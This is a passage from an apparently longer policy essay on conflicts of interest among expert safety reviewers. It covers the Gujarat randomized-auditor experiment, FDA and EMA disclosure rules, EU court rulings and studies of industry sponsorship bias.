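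Companies can also pressure an agency that controls a panel's membership. In 2007 the EPA removed the toxicologist Deborah Rice as chair of a panel on flame retardants after the American Chemistry Council accused her of bias. PBS's *Ouster of Scientist from EPA Panel Shows Industry Clout* (2013) describes her as having no ties to industry. A rule that lets companies object to a reviewer should therefore require them to do so publicly, by a fixed date, and with evidence of a specific tie.

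### A public body decides and the company pays

Company money does less harm when the company cannot decide who receives it. Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug manufacturers user fees, which now exceed $4 million for an application with clinical data. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. It cannot choose which scientists will read the application, and if it dislikes them, it cannot seek US approval from another agency.

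User fees give companies influence as a group. The FDA negotiates the fee programme with industry representatives every five years, and the agreement includes deadlines for reviewing applications. A large part of the drug-review budget depends on the programme being renewed. No single manufacturer can punish a reviewer by withholding a fee, but the industry can press for faster reviews of all products. Congress could reduce that pressure by funding more of the reviews from taxes.

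The United Kingdom makes financial companies pay for individual outside reviews. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a report on a bank or other financial company by a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the scope. It can let the company hire a reviewer the regulator has approved or, since 2013, appoint the reviewer itself and bill the company.

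Direct appointment by the regulator is the stronger version, because a bank that signs the contract is still the reviewer's client and may have a say in which candidates the regulator considers. But the large professional firms that carry out these reviews also sell services to banks, so even a directly appointed firm might soften a report on a bank it hopes to advise next year. Banning the firm from selling other services to the bank for a few years after the review would address this more directly than another declaration form.

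A report may go unpublished even when a public body chooses the reviewer. After one such review, of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, the regulator released only a summary. The full report became public when a parliamentary committee published it in February 2018. The rules for a review should specify, before it begins, who will publish the report and what they may remove from it.

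### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on how reviewers are chosen and paid comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

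The system already had several safeguards of the kind used in financial auditing. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

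The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to the new system for two years and left the rest under the ordinary one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
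3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers first calculated a difference for each pollutant:

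difference = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts all the pollutants on one scale. If an auditor reported 140 units, the back-check found 220 and the standard deviation was 160, the difference would be −80 units, or −0.5 standard deviations. The researchers averaged these standardized differences separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results.

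Near the end of the second year, they also back-checked a sample of factories under the ordinary system without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from factory boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the back-checks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

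The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. This suggests that the firms were responding to how they were chosen and paid, and that a conflict rule aimed only at screening out dishonest auditors would have missed much of the problem. Some misreporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for soot and dust, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

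About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the drop, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the average effect also came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11.

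The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warned that these figures rested on strong assumptions and left out some of the factories' costs.

### From pollution readings to expert judgment

The experiment tested all four parts together, so the effect of random assignment or central payment alone is unknown. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argued that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, auditors might keep a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Even with checks, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned.

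Back-checks are the hardest part to copy in a safety review. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later. But if a reviewer decides that a heart attack in a drug trial was probably unrelated to the drug, nobody can look up the true answer, and a second expert may honestly disagree. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other would be a mistake, because it would reward them for guessing the majority view.

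A second team can check some parts of a review by rerunning the statistics, comparing a sample of case records with the published tables, or repeating a laboratory test. For questions of judgment, the body in charge could give a random fifth of the files to a second reviewer who has not seen the first report. One disagreement would mean little, but a reviewer who was more favourable than her colleagues in nine cases out of ten would deserve a closer look.

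Random assignment also requires interchangeable reviewers. In the first year of the experiment, Gujarat had 42 audit firms that could all take the same kinds of samples. But there may be only five people who understand a rare side effect, and some of them will have conflicts. An agency could still draw at random from the qualified people without disqualifying ties. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than a year where a newcomer needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would also suit reviews of complicated products.

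Despite these differences, I think the central finding should carry over to expert review. Gujarat's auditors misreported numbers that another team could easily check, even though the penalties could have ended their business. An expert making a close judgment has more room to favour a client, and the bias is harder to prove. Random assignment and central payment remove the financial reason to favour the client, even where nobody can verify the answer.

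### Pooled funds and the Health Effects Institute

A pooled fund is a permanent arrangement for paying reviewers centrally. Companies pay into it, and a body that none of them controls chooses the reviewers, sets the questions and pays the fees. This prevents a company from rewarding a favourable reviewer with more work or dropping a harsh one.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has run for decades on shared money from parties who distrust each other. The EPA and car manufacturers set it up in 1980 to study the health effects of air pollution, and for most of its history each side has provided about half of its core budget. One committee of scientists selects the research, and a second committee, which had no part in the selection, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whichever side they help.

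The Health Effects Institute's best-known review concerned two American studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. In the 1990s, when the EPA was using the studies to justify stricter limits, industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the underlying data. The original researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so instead of releasing the data publicly, they gave it to a new team that the institute, rather than either side, had chosen. In 2000 the team reported that it had largely confirmed the findings.

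The institute is only a partial model, because it mainly commissions research and does not routinely review companies' applications. It also has two funders with opposing interests, which makes it harder for either to dominate. A fund supported by a single industry would lack that balance and need other protections. This also matters for the funds proposed for AI evaluators.

Contributions should be compulsory and follow a formula set by law or by the regulator. If they are voluntary, a company can threaten to leave the fund after a bad review. That threat is weak if the fund has 50 contributors of similar size, but it could be decisive if one company provides 60% of the budget. A reserve covering a year or two of work would give the fund time to replace the money.

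The fund also needs its own conflict-of-interest rules, because its managers take over the power that sponsors used to have. Companies could nominate some board members, but should not hold a majority of seats or see which reviewers are under consideration. A sponsor should be able to object that a reviewer works for a competitor, but not to suggest a replacement, because it could then keep objecting until it got a reviewer it preferred.

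Fees have to cover the cost of the work. Gujarat's ordinary audits were cheap partly because auditors could skip the measurements, and a fund that matched those prices would get similarly incomplete work. A flat fee for each type of review, fixed before anyone sees the evidence, would keep the fund from paying more to reviewers it finds agreeable.

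## Checking declarations and enforcing the rules

The cardiologist in the earlier example declared everything. If she had left out her $12,000 of shares, the FDA would probably not have noticed, because it relies on members to report their own interests. People usually discover undeclared interests by comparing the declaration with a record that the reviewer did not write.

### How undeclared interests come to light

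The best such record for American doctors is Open Payments, a public database run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency in charge of public health insurance. Since August 2013, manufacturers of drugs and medical devices have had to report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals, including speaking fees, travel and research money. The government can fine a manufacturer that leaves out a payment, so manufacturers have a reason to report money that an adviser might prefer not to declare. An official could use the database to confirm the cardiologist's $5,000 speaking fee in a few minutes.

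The database would not show her shares, because it leaves out holdings in publicly traded companies. It also omits toxicologists and statisticians who are not clinicians, and makers of pesticides and food additives do not report to it. In those fields, an agency could require each sponsor to list the experts it has paid in the past three years. The agency could then compare that list with the reviewers' declarations. EFSA already compares two separate notifications in this way to find missing studies.

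In 2004, congressional investigators asked drug companies which scientists at the National Institutes of Health they had paid, and found consulting deals that the scientists had never reported to their employer.

Auditors more often find that nobody read the forms carefully. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2009 that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had approved forms with at least one omission for 97% of its outside advisers in 2007. For 64%, the CDC had failed to identify or resolve a potential conflict of interest, and 3% had voted on matters that their waivers barred them from. An omission could be minor, so the 97% figure is more a measure of careless paperwork than of undisclosed financial interests. In 2019, GAO found a similar weakness at the EPA, where 17 of 74 disclosure forms lacked an ethics official's signature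 and date.

Journalists have exposed some of the best-known conflicts of interest. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, one newspaper revealed that two members of a committee on the safety of the diabetes drug troglitazone had significant ties to the drug's manufacturer. Another found that 92% of the FDA's drug committee meetings between January 1998 and June 2000 included at least one voting member with a conflict.

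According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, EMA checks each declaration before a scientific advice procedure begins. This catches experts who declare a disqualifying interest, but not those who hide one. EMA relies on its own inquiries, tips, and outsiders who read the published declarations to find hidden interests.

### Payments after the vote

Reporters for the journal Science (2018) used Open Payments to look for money that FDA advisers received after voting. They took 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014 for psychiatric, arthritic, heart and kidney conditions, and identified 107 doctors who had voted on them in committee. They then searched for each doctor in the payment records for 2013 to 2016 and in the disclosures in journal articles.

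The reporters counted money from the drug's maker and from competitors, which they defined as companies selling or researching drugs of the same class or for the same condition. They also counted research funds paid to a doctor's institution, reasoning that such funds help a scientist's career even if they do not raise her salary.

Forty of the 107 doctors had received more than $10,000 from these companies. Twenty-six of them received more than $100,000, and seven received more than $1 million. The 17 who received the most took in over $26 million from industry in total, 94% of it from companies whose drugs they had reviewed or from those companies' competitors.

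The cardiologist Jonathan Halperin served on a 2010 committee that voted seven to one for AstraZeneca's blood thinner Brilinta. From 2013 to 2016, AstraZeneca and its competitors paid or reimbursed him more than $200,000 for consulting, fees and accommodation. AstraZeneca also reported nearly $2 million in research payments associated with him. He said this money went to Duke University for a large trial whose data monitoring committee he chaired. He also said the prospect of payment had not influenced his vote, but agreed that the hope of future rewards could bias people.

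The FDA's rules did not forbid any of these later payments. An adviser had to declare a prospective employer, but not fees that she hoped to earn. The investigation does not show that the votes caused the payments. It had no comparison group of similar specialists who never sat on a committee, and companies would pay leading cardiologists anyway. It covered only drugs that the FDA approved, so it could not test whether companies paid less to advisers who had helped to block a drug.

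The money received before the votes is more troubling. Of the 17 top earners, 11 had acknowledged in journal articles that they received support from a competitor around the time of the meeting or in the year before it. Five of the 11 had also received support from the maker of a drug under review. The FDA announced none of these ties and issued no waivers for them.

Some of the ties may have been lawful because they had ended, were exempt or were covered by an authorisation that the FDA does not publish. But when *Science* asked for the disclosure forms of Halperin and another cardiologist, Christopher Granger, the FDA said it could not find them. It refused to release a third adviser's form on privacy grounds. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the advisers left the ties off their forms or the FDA saw the ties and accepted them.

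FDA staff can also benefit after they leave the agency. Science found that 11 of 16 medical examiners who worked on the 28 approvals and then left for other jobs went on to work for or advise companies they had recently regulated. The three former officials whose careers it described apparently followed the law, which lets former employees take such jobs but restricts some of them from representing a company before the agency.

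A cooling-off period would address both problems. Some medical societies already ask the doctors who write their treatment guidelines to avoid financial ties with affected companies for a time afterwards. A rule for reviewers could bar personal fees from the sponsor and its close competitors for two years after a vote, and Open Payments would make compliance easy to check. The rule might deter some experts, as the former FDA commissioner David Kessler warned. But *Science* found that 47 of 118 advisers (107 doctors and 11 government scientists) had taken less than $800 from drug companies after serving, so many advisers would lose little income under a ban.

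### Sanctions for reviewers

The mildest response to a conflict is to keep the reviewer out of one matter. It is also the only response with regularly reported figures. GAO found that it affected fewer than one in ten invitations to the FDA's opioid and cancer drugs committees.

Removal from the committee is an appropriate penalty for a reviewer who hid an interest. EMA has a "breach of trust" procedure for experts who conceal an interest deliberately or through gross negligence. The agency can exclude the expert from its work and must consider whether the concealment damaged any assessment the expert took part in. US officials can usually dismiss advisory committee members without proving misconduct, which makes removal quick but open to abuse.

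An adviser who breaks the criminal conflict statute faces up to a year in prison, or five years if the violation was wilful. The government can instead seek a civil penalty, which the statute originally set at up to $50,000 per violation or the amount the person received, whichever is greater. Lying on a federal disclosure form is a separate crime that also carries up to five years.

Prosecutions are rare, and the two best-known health cases involved government officials rather than outside reviewers. Lester Crawford, a former FDA commissioner, pleaded guilty in 2006 to having a conflict of interest and falsely reporting his shares in companies the agency regulated. He received probation and was fined about $90,000. That same year, Trey Sunderland, an Alzheimer's researcher at the National Institutes of Health, admitted taking about $285,000 in unauthorised consulting fees from Pfizer. He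 received probation and had to give up $300,000.

A prosecutor is unlikely to charge a professor who forgot to declare a $3,000 lecture fee, so rules also need penalties between a quiet correction and a criminal case. An agency could publish the corrected declaration, take back the fee it paid her for the review, or bar her from its committees for a few years. It should also check whether her contribution affected the review's result, because punishing her does not help a company or a patient who relied on a flawed review.

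### Three cases before the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul a decision because an expert with a conflict of interest helped prepare it. Three cases about medicines show what a company has to prove.

**August Wolff (2019).** The German company Dr. August Wolff sold Linoladiol N, an oestrogen cream for menopausal symptoms. Germany's medicines regulator had refused to renew the cream's authorisation, and the company had sued. While that dispute continued, the regulator referred the safety of such creams to EMA's committee on human medicines. The committee's rapporteur worked for the German regulator. The European Commission, which takes the final decision on EMA's advice, then severely restricted the cream's use.

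The court held that objective impartiality requires an EU body to offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias, whatever the individual expert actually thought or did. The rapporteur worked for an authority that was already fighting the company, which raised such a doubt even though the rapporteur had no reported tie to industry. The rest of the committee could not remove that doubt because a rapporteur has so much influence over the assessment. The company won, and its lawyers, Oppenhoff & Partner, described the case as a fourteen-year one in *After a 14-year court case* (2019).

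**Pharma Mar (2023).** In 2018 the Commission refused to authorise Aplidin, a drug for the bone marrow cancer multiple myeloma, after EMA's committee advised against it. Pharma Mar, the Spanish company behind the drug, objected to two professors on the expert group that EMA had consulted. Both had ties to a university hospital that controlled a cell therapy centre, and EMA's rules counted the centre as a pharmaceutical company. One of the professors had also declared work on rival drugs. The General Court, a lower EU court, treated the whole hospital as a pharmaceutical company and annulled the refusal.

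Germany and Estonia, which were not parties to the original case, appealed and won in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (2023). The court read EMA's policy as exempting research organisations, including university hospitals, because they mainly provide care, teaching and non-commercial research. It also considered that, under the lower court's view, all 4,656 workers at Estonia's only university hospital would have counted as employees of a drug company, although only four made medicines.

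The exemption did not cover the commercial unit, so anyone who worked for or collaborated with the cell therapy centre still could not advise EMA. The court sent the case back without deciding the dispute over rival drugs, so its ruling did not establish that the expert group had been impartial. Pharma Mar announced in 2024 that the Commission had revoked the refusal.

**D & A Pharma (2024).** The French company D & A Pharma applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. EMA's committee gave a negative opinion, and the company asked for a re-examination. The committee consulted a specially assembled expert group and again gave a negative opinion. The Commission refused authorisation in 2020. One expert in the group was leading a European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence. A second advised the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen.

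The General Court had seen no problem. It reasoned that the drugs did not compete, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus for people who wanted to stop. It also thought the group's collective opinion would limit any one expert's influence, and that the company had not pointed to a biased statement by either expert.

In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected each step of the lower court's reasoning. It held that the lower court should have looked at all the evidence on competition, because a doctor might switch a patient from one drug to the other as the symptoms changed. Issuing the opinion collectively did not remove the problem, because any member could sway the discussion. The company also could not be expected to quote a biased remark from a confidential meeting.

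The court also rejected an interpretation of EMA's policy that allowed an expert to join the group while running a trial of a rival drug. The trial's sponsor might gain a great deal if EMA rejected Hopveus. EMA had to balance impartiality against the need for good scientific advice, but it could not relax its restrictions too far just to have more experts available.

D & A Pharma won, but the court annulled the refusal for a different formal reason, the choice of expert group. In its guidelines, EMA had promised that its committee would consult the standing expert group for the field if a company asked in good time and gave reasons. The committee had called a special group instead of the standing one on psychiatry, without finding that alcohol dependence fell mainly outside psychiatry. The court did not decide whether AD 04 and Hopveus were rivals.

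The three judgments give companies a manageable burden of proof. A company must identify a tie that would raise a legitimate doubt, and the agency must show that its safeguards were strong enough to remove that doubt. Pharma Mar limits the principle by requiring the tie to reach the expert or her part of the institution. Otherwise, a large hospital's smallest commercial unit could disqualify thousands of people.

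### What EMA changed after the rulings

EMA acted within days of the D & A Pharma judgment. It had consulted its neurology group about the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi on 11 March 2024, three days before the ruling. According to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024), the drug company Eisai announced on 22 March that EMA had annulled the group's advice over a possible conflict. This delayed the review, even though nobody had shown that the advice was wrong.

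The agency then rewrote its policy. The European Medicines Agency's *Revision of EMA Policy 0044* (2025) explains the main changes:

- A current interest in one product now restricts the expert's work on other products for the same condition, and not only on that product.
- Restricted experts must stay out of the discussion as well as the final deliberations and the vote. The old policy had let someone running a company's trial join a discussion of the drug in question.
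- Similar restrictions apply to the main committees and to the expert groups that advise them. The groups had previously had looser rules.
- A unit of a hospital or university that makes medicines can count as a company, while the rest of the institution does not.

EMA also made every expert fill in a new, blank declaration form, so they could not carry over old answers without thinking about them. Anyone who had not submitted the new form by 1 May 2025 could not take part in work covered by the policy until they did.

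A public consultation in late 2024 drew 35 comments and led to clarifications but no major changes, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Revised rules on handling of competing interests published*. BioMed Alliance (2024), which represents medical research societies, feared the rules would reduce the supply of highly qualified experts and the quality of their advice. BioArctic, the Swedish company that originally developed Leqembi, similarly predicted a "substantial debilitating impact" on Europe's ability to evaluate new kinds of treatment, according to the agency's *Overview of comments received on the draft revision of EMA’s Policy* (2025).

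A shortage of eligible experts is most plausible for rare diseases, where the few specialists may all have worked on trials of competing drugs. EMA can still question these specialists as expert witnesses. But it should count how often it fails to fill a seat, since neither side has yet shown how large the shortage is.

### Why US courts rarely correct a panel

American companies have a much harder time challenging an expert panel. In 2011, an FDA committee reported that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. Tobacco companies sued over three members who had advised makers of quit-smoking products and testified against tobacco companies in court. In 2014, a federal judge agreed that the members had conflicts, ordered the FDA to change the committee's membership, and barred the agency from using the report.

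A federal appeals court in Washington overturned that decision in 2016 without deciding whether the members had conflicts. It held that the companies lacked standing to sue because they had not shown actual or imminent harm. The FDA had not yet restricted menthol cigarettes and might never do so. In D & A Pharma, by contrast, the Commission had already refused the drug, so the company's harm was clear. A US company that waits for the final decision can challenge it, but the agency may then argue that it relied on its own staff's analysis rather than the committee's advice.

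The main US law on advisory committees requires their membership to be "fairly balanced" and protects their advice from inappropriate influence. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce these provisions. In 1989, consumer groups complained that a federal committee on food safety had industry members but no consumer advocates. They lost, and one of the three appeals judges thought the law gave courts no usable standard for judging balance. An appeals court in California took the same view in 2008 in a case about trade committees. Other courts, including the appeals court in Boston in 2020, have let such claims proceed.

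US courts are more willing to act when an agency breaks a clear procedure or fails to explain a change of policy. In 1994, for instance, an appeals court barred the government from using a scientific report on a rare fish because the panel that wrote it had not followed the law on advisory committees. The limits on court review matter most when officials use conflict rules to exclude experts, because the experts often have no right to a hearing and the courts may not consider whether the new panel is any better.

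### Removing a critic: Deborah Rice

The EPA removed Deborah Rice, who worked for the state of Maine, from its flame-retardant panel after the chemical industry complained. She had chaired the panel's review of the EPA's draft assessment of decaBDE, a chemical used in electronics, and had told Maine's legislature that the state should phase the chemical out.

The EPA said that her testimony created the perception of a conflict. The concern was reasonable because she had taken a public position on the chemical under review. But it concerned bias rather than money, so the EPA could have balanced her opinion with an opposing one.

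Instead, the EPA removed her after the panel had finished, and deleted her comments from its report. It said that the deletion did not affect its conclusions, which makes the deletion harder to justify. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, then identified 17 members of other EPA panels who had kept their places despite having industry ties or having publicly defended the chemicals concerned. A House committee opened an investigation into the difference in treatment.

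In 2009, the FDA similarly withdrew cardiologist Sanjay Kaul's invitation to a meeting on the blood thinner prasugrel after the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, brought up his published criticism of the drug. The remaining panel members unanimously supported approval. The FDA later admitted that it should not have removed him.

### Excluding a whole group: the EPA's grant holders

In October 2017 the EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years, and that advisers should be independent of the agency they advise. Scientists had to give up either their grant or their seat. The rule did not apply to people whose grants went through state, local or tribal governments.

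The White House budget office had considered the same concern when it wrote its peer-review bulletin, and had decided that grants won in open competition were acceptable. Critics also pointed out that Pruitt had set no similar bar for scientists with industry funding, so the policy made it easier for a company's consultant to serve than for a university researcher.

Three courts ruled against the EPA in 2020. A federal judge in New York struck down the bar because the agency had not given a reasoned explanation for it. The appeals court in Boston revived a separate lawsuit that a lower court had dismissed. In April, the appeals court in Washington held that the EPA had not explained why it no longer considered such grants compatible with committee service. The EPA dropped the policy that summer.

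None of the courts ruled out treating a grant as a conflict, so an agency could adopt the same bar again if it explained its reasons and addressed the evidence against it. The rulings therefore protect experts from unexplained exclusions, though an exclusion that an agency has explained could still be unfair.

In March 2021 the next administration's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed all the members of the agency's two main scientific committees, more than 40 people, because he thought the grant bar and other departures from normal practice had distorted their selection. Dismissed members could apply again. A lawsuit over the replacement committees failed. Regan had a better reason than a general complaint of bias, since courts had just found the old policy unlawful, but he also removed people without asking whether each had a conflict.

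### Dismissing the vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. He said that persistent conflicts of interest had turned the committee into a rubber stamp, and that only a "clean sweep" would restore public confidence. His department also justified the dismissals by saying that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of members until 2028.

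Kennedy did not identify a disqualifying tie for each member. The inspector general had found omissions in 97% of forms across the CDC's committees in 2007, but Kennedy had earlier cited that figure as the share of vaccine advisers with conflicts. The dismissed members replied that the CDC had screened them before appointment, and that they declared conflicts at meetings and did not vote on affected matters. By then, declared conflicts on the committee had become uncommon.

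Two days later, Kennedy named eight new members. At least two of them, Martin Kulldorff and Robert Malone, had worked as experts for people suing the vaccine manufacturer Merck. Expert-witness work is a financial tie even when it is done for a company's opponents. A rule strict enough to justify dismissing all the old members would have required close scrutiny of both men.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged Kennedy's vaccine policies in federal court in Boston, and later added the new committee to the case. In March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had probably broken the law on advisory committees when he rebuilt the committee. Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members and the votes the new committee had taken. The order was preliminary, and the government said it would appeal. The judge could rule on the committee's balance partly because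 the appeals court in Boston had allowed such claims in 2020.

### Signs of selective enforcement

An official can use a conflict-of-interest rule to remove a critic as well as to keep a panel impartial. The clearest way to tell which is happening is to compare how the agency treats reviewers with similar ties to opposing sides. Suppose an agency has 20 reviewers who have consulted for manufacturers and 10 who have testified against them. If it removes one of the 20 and five of the 10, it has excluded 5% of the first group and 50% of the second. There may be a good explanation, such as larger fees in the second group, but the agency should have to give it. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the agency publishes its exclusions as well as its waivers.

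Timing also matters. EMA announced its new rules months before they took effect and applied them to every expert. The EPA judged Rice unsuitable only after she had completed her work and a trade association had objected. An agency may discover a conflict late because a reviewer concealed a payment, but Rice's testimony was public. If an agency reopens finished reviews over conflicts, it should do so regardless of which way the conflicted expert leaned.

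An agency that decides even-handedly names the reviewer's tie and the matter it affects. The reviewer can then correct a mistake, and the remedy can usually be limited, such as sitting out one vote. Kennedy's reason applied to the whole committee, so a member could not have kept her seat by proving she had no ties to any manufacturer. Dismissing everyone may be justified if the appointment process was unlawful, but the agency should then let former members compete for their places.

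Replacements should meet the same standard that the removed members failed. If officials remove members over company money and appoint people who earned fees from the company's opponents, the panel still has a conflict of interest, but in the opposite direction. To guard against this, an agency can have ethics staff screen old and new members under one written standard, without knowing how any of them is expected to vote.

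## Whether conflicts change reviewers' conclusions

Conflict-of-interest rules take up agencies' time and sometimes exclude good experts, so it matters whether conflicts change what reviewers conclude. Researchers have asked whether company sponsorship changes the evidence, whether reviewers' ties change their judgment, and whether the rules reduce either effect. They have the most evidence on sponsorship and the least on whether the rules work.

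### Does sponsorship change the evidence?

The largest body of evidence is in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical research. They collected 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

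The reviewers reported most of their results as risk ratios, which here means the share of sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome. If 60 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies found the same.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
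|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | No grade reported |

The review provides very little evidence about harms, which matter most to safety reviewers. The confidence interval is so wide that sponsored studies could be anywhere from much less likely to nearly three times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on harms. The review's findings are firmer on whether products work and how researchers describe their results.

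Sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual measures of quality. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A reviewer using a standard checklist could therefore give a sponsored trial full marks and miss whatever biased its result. For example, a carefully run trial can favour a new drug by comparing it with too low a dose of an old one.

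*Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said it provided "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases drug studies. That claim is too strong because funding was not randomly assigned. Companies see early data and can drop weak products, so their trials may succeed more often partly because they test better drugs. But this would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies match their own results less often than those of other studies. This suggests that sponsorship affects how results are interpreted. A reviewer can check for this by reading the results before the conclusions.

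*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a newer study that included 409 industry-sponsored trials, points the same way. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those that also had other funding. The difference could reflect which trials attract outside funders.

Sponsorship does not always inflate results, though. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs and found smaller benefits in the company-sponsored ones. The companies may have wanted accurate estimates before paying for human trials. Yet the conclusions favoured the statin in 18 of 19 sponsored studies, compared with 21 of 28 others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

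There is good evidence that sponsored studies report more favourable efficacy results and conclusions, and moderate evidence that sponsorship is part of the cause. The case that sponsorship also affects safety results depends more on companies' incentives and control over research than on measured differences.

### How FDA committee members vote

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting member or consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Voting members and consultants had conflicts in 28% of their attendances, but the FDA rarely excluded anyone.

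To study voting, the researchers selected one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about a specific product. They then compared members with and without conflicts at the same meeting, since a good drug will get more votes from everybody. This meant setting aside meetings with unanimous votes or no conflicts, which left a small sample:

- With any relevant conflict, members were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03–1.17, 23 meetings).
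- With ties to a competitor, they were 1.20 times as likely to vote for it (1.12–1.28, 18 meetings).
- With ties to the sponsor, they were 0.74 times as likely (0.39–1.39, 11 meetings), a result too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

If 60% of members without conflicts voted for a drug, a ratio of 1.10 would mean that 66% of members with conflicts did.

The result for members with ties to competitors is odd, because they voted against their apparent financial interest. The researchers suggested that a tie to any company might indicate a favourable attitude to industry in general. The FDA may also have screened out more of the members with serious ties to the sponsor.

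The researchers checked the results with a simulation. If eight of ten members without conflicts had voted yes at a meeting, the simulation gave each conflicted member at that meeting an 80% chance of voting yes. It simulated every meeting 100,000 times. For members with ties to competitors, it predicted about 30 yes votes, with a 95% range of 23.5 to 34.5, but those members actually cast 36. The other groups' votes did not differ significantly from the predictions.

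Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favourable at eight and did not change at four. The majority stayed on the same side at every meeting. Some of the shift in margins is arithmetic rather than evidence of bias. For example, removing three conflicted members from a 12–0 vote for a drug cuts the margin from 12 votes to nine, even though everyone agreed.

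The paper overstated what its figure of 1.10 meant by saying that each conflicted person made the *meeting* 10% more likely to favour the drug. The figure describes how an individual votes. A change in one person's vote usually has a much smaller effect on the committee's decision.

In a 2009 study commissioned by the FDA, Eastern Research Group examined advisory committee votes from 2001 to 2008. It found no statistically significant relationship between members' financial ties and their votes, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016). Lurie's team also found no statistically significant relationship between ties to the sponsor and votes.

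### Ties to one company or several

A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It distinguished members who had ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

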